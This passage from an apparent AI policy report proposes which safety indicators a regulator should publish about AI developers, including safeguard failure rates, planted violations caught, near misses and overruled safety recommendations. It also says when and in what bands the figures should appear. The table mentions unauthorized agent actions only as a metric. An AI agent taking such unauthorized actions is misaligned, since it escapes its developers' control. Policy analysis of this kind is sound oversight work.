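A regulator could decide whether to publish each candidate indicator by asking whether publication would help an attacker, discourage companies from recording problems, expose an employee or trade secret, or mislead readers. Figures that raise none of these problems could appear every quarter under the company's name. Others could appear later or as a range, and the rest would go only to the regulator. The placements below are proposals.

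| Figure | Who sees it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notification time | Public | The affected organization can confirm it, and attackers gain little |
| Incidents that harmed people or compromised outsiders' systems | Public, once contained | Victims already know, and others may need to check their systems |
| Rollbacks and withdrawals of public models | Public | Customers notice them anyway |
| Wrongful refusal rate and test coverage | Public, without naming untested products | Shows what the safeguards cost and how far the test applies |
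| Dangerous-capability scores | Public at release, without hazardous details | Developers already publish many in system cards |
| Safeguard failure rate on a common test | Public in ranges, one quarter late | Gives the company time to repair a weakness |
| Share of planted violations caught | Public in ranges, one quarter late | Helps readers interpret incident counts without exposing particular gaps |
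| Other unauthorized agent actions | Public one year late | Companies often find more cases when they search old records |
| Overdue serious vulnerabilities | Public in ranges, one quarter late | A current, exact count could attract attackers |
| Staff willingness to report, by survey | Public yearly, in company-wide ranges | Protects small teams |
| Safeguard failure rate in live use | Regulator | Too uncertain for a ranking |
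| Near misses | Regulator | Publication would reward companies that look less |
| Detection time | Regulator | Careful searches of old records make it worse, and it shows intruders how long they have |
| Penetration tests and access to weights | Regulator | Could help a thief |
| Postponed releases and overruled safety recommendations | Regulator | Publicity could discourage caution or written warnings |
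| Employee concerns and retaliation findings | Regulator | A small count could identify someone, and a low one is ambiguous |
| Agent-hours and tasks | Regulator | Commercially sensitive |

The rule would need to define the bands in advance. With bands of under 1%, 1–5% and above 5%, a company whose model failed 0.9% of 3,000 test prompts would look better than one whose model failed 1.1%, although chance could easily explain the difference. The regulator could list a company in both bands when its uncertainty interval includes the boundary between them.

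The delay also needs a limit. If publication waited until a company had fixed the problem, the company could keep a bad result secret by not fixing the problem. A regulator could instead allow one extension for a weakness that would be dangerous to reveal, and then publish the range without describing the weakness.

The risk of inaction is greatest for the figures in the last seven rows, because they would be secret and only the regulator would know if one had worsened. The regulator could publish a short yearly statement for each company, recording whether the company filed on time, whether any confidential figure crossed a threshold, and whether an explanation, outside test or inspection followed. A legislative committee could then ask to see the figures in a closed session, though California would first have to extend its sharing rule to cover them.
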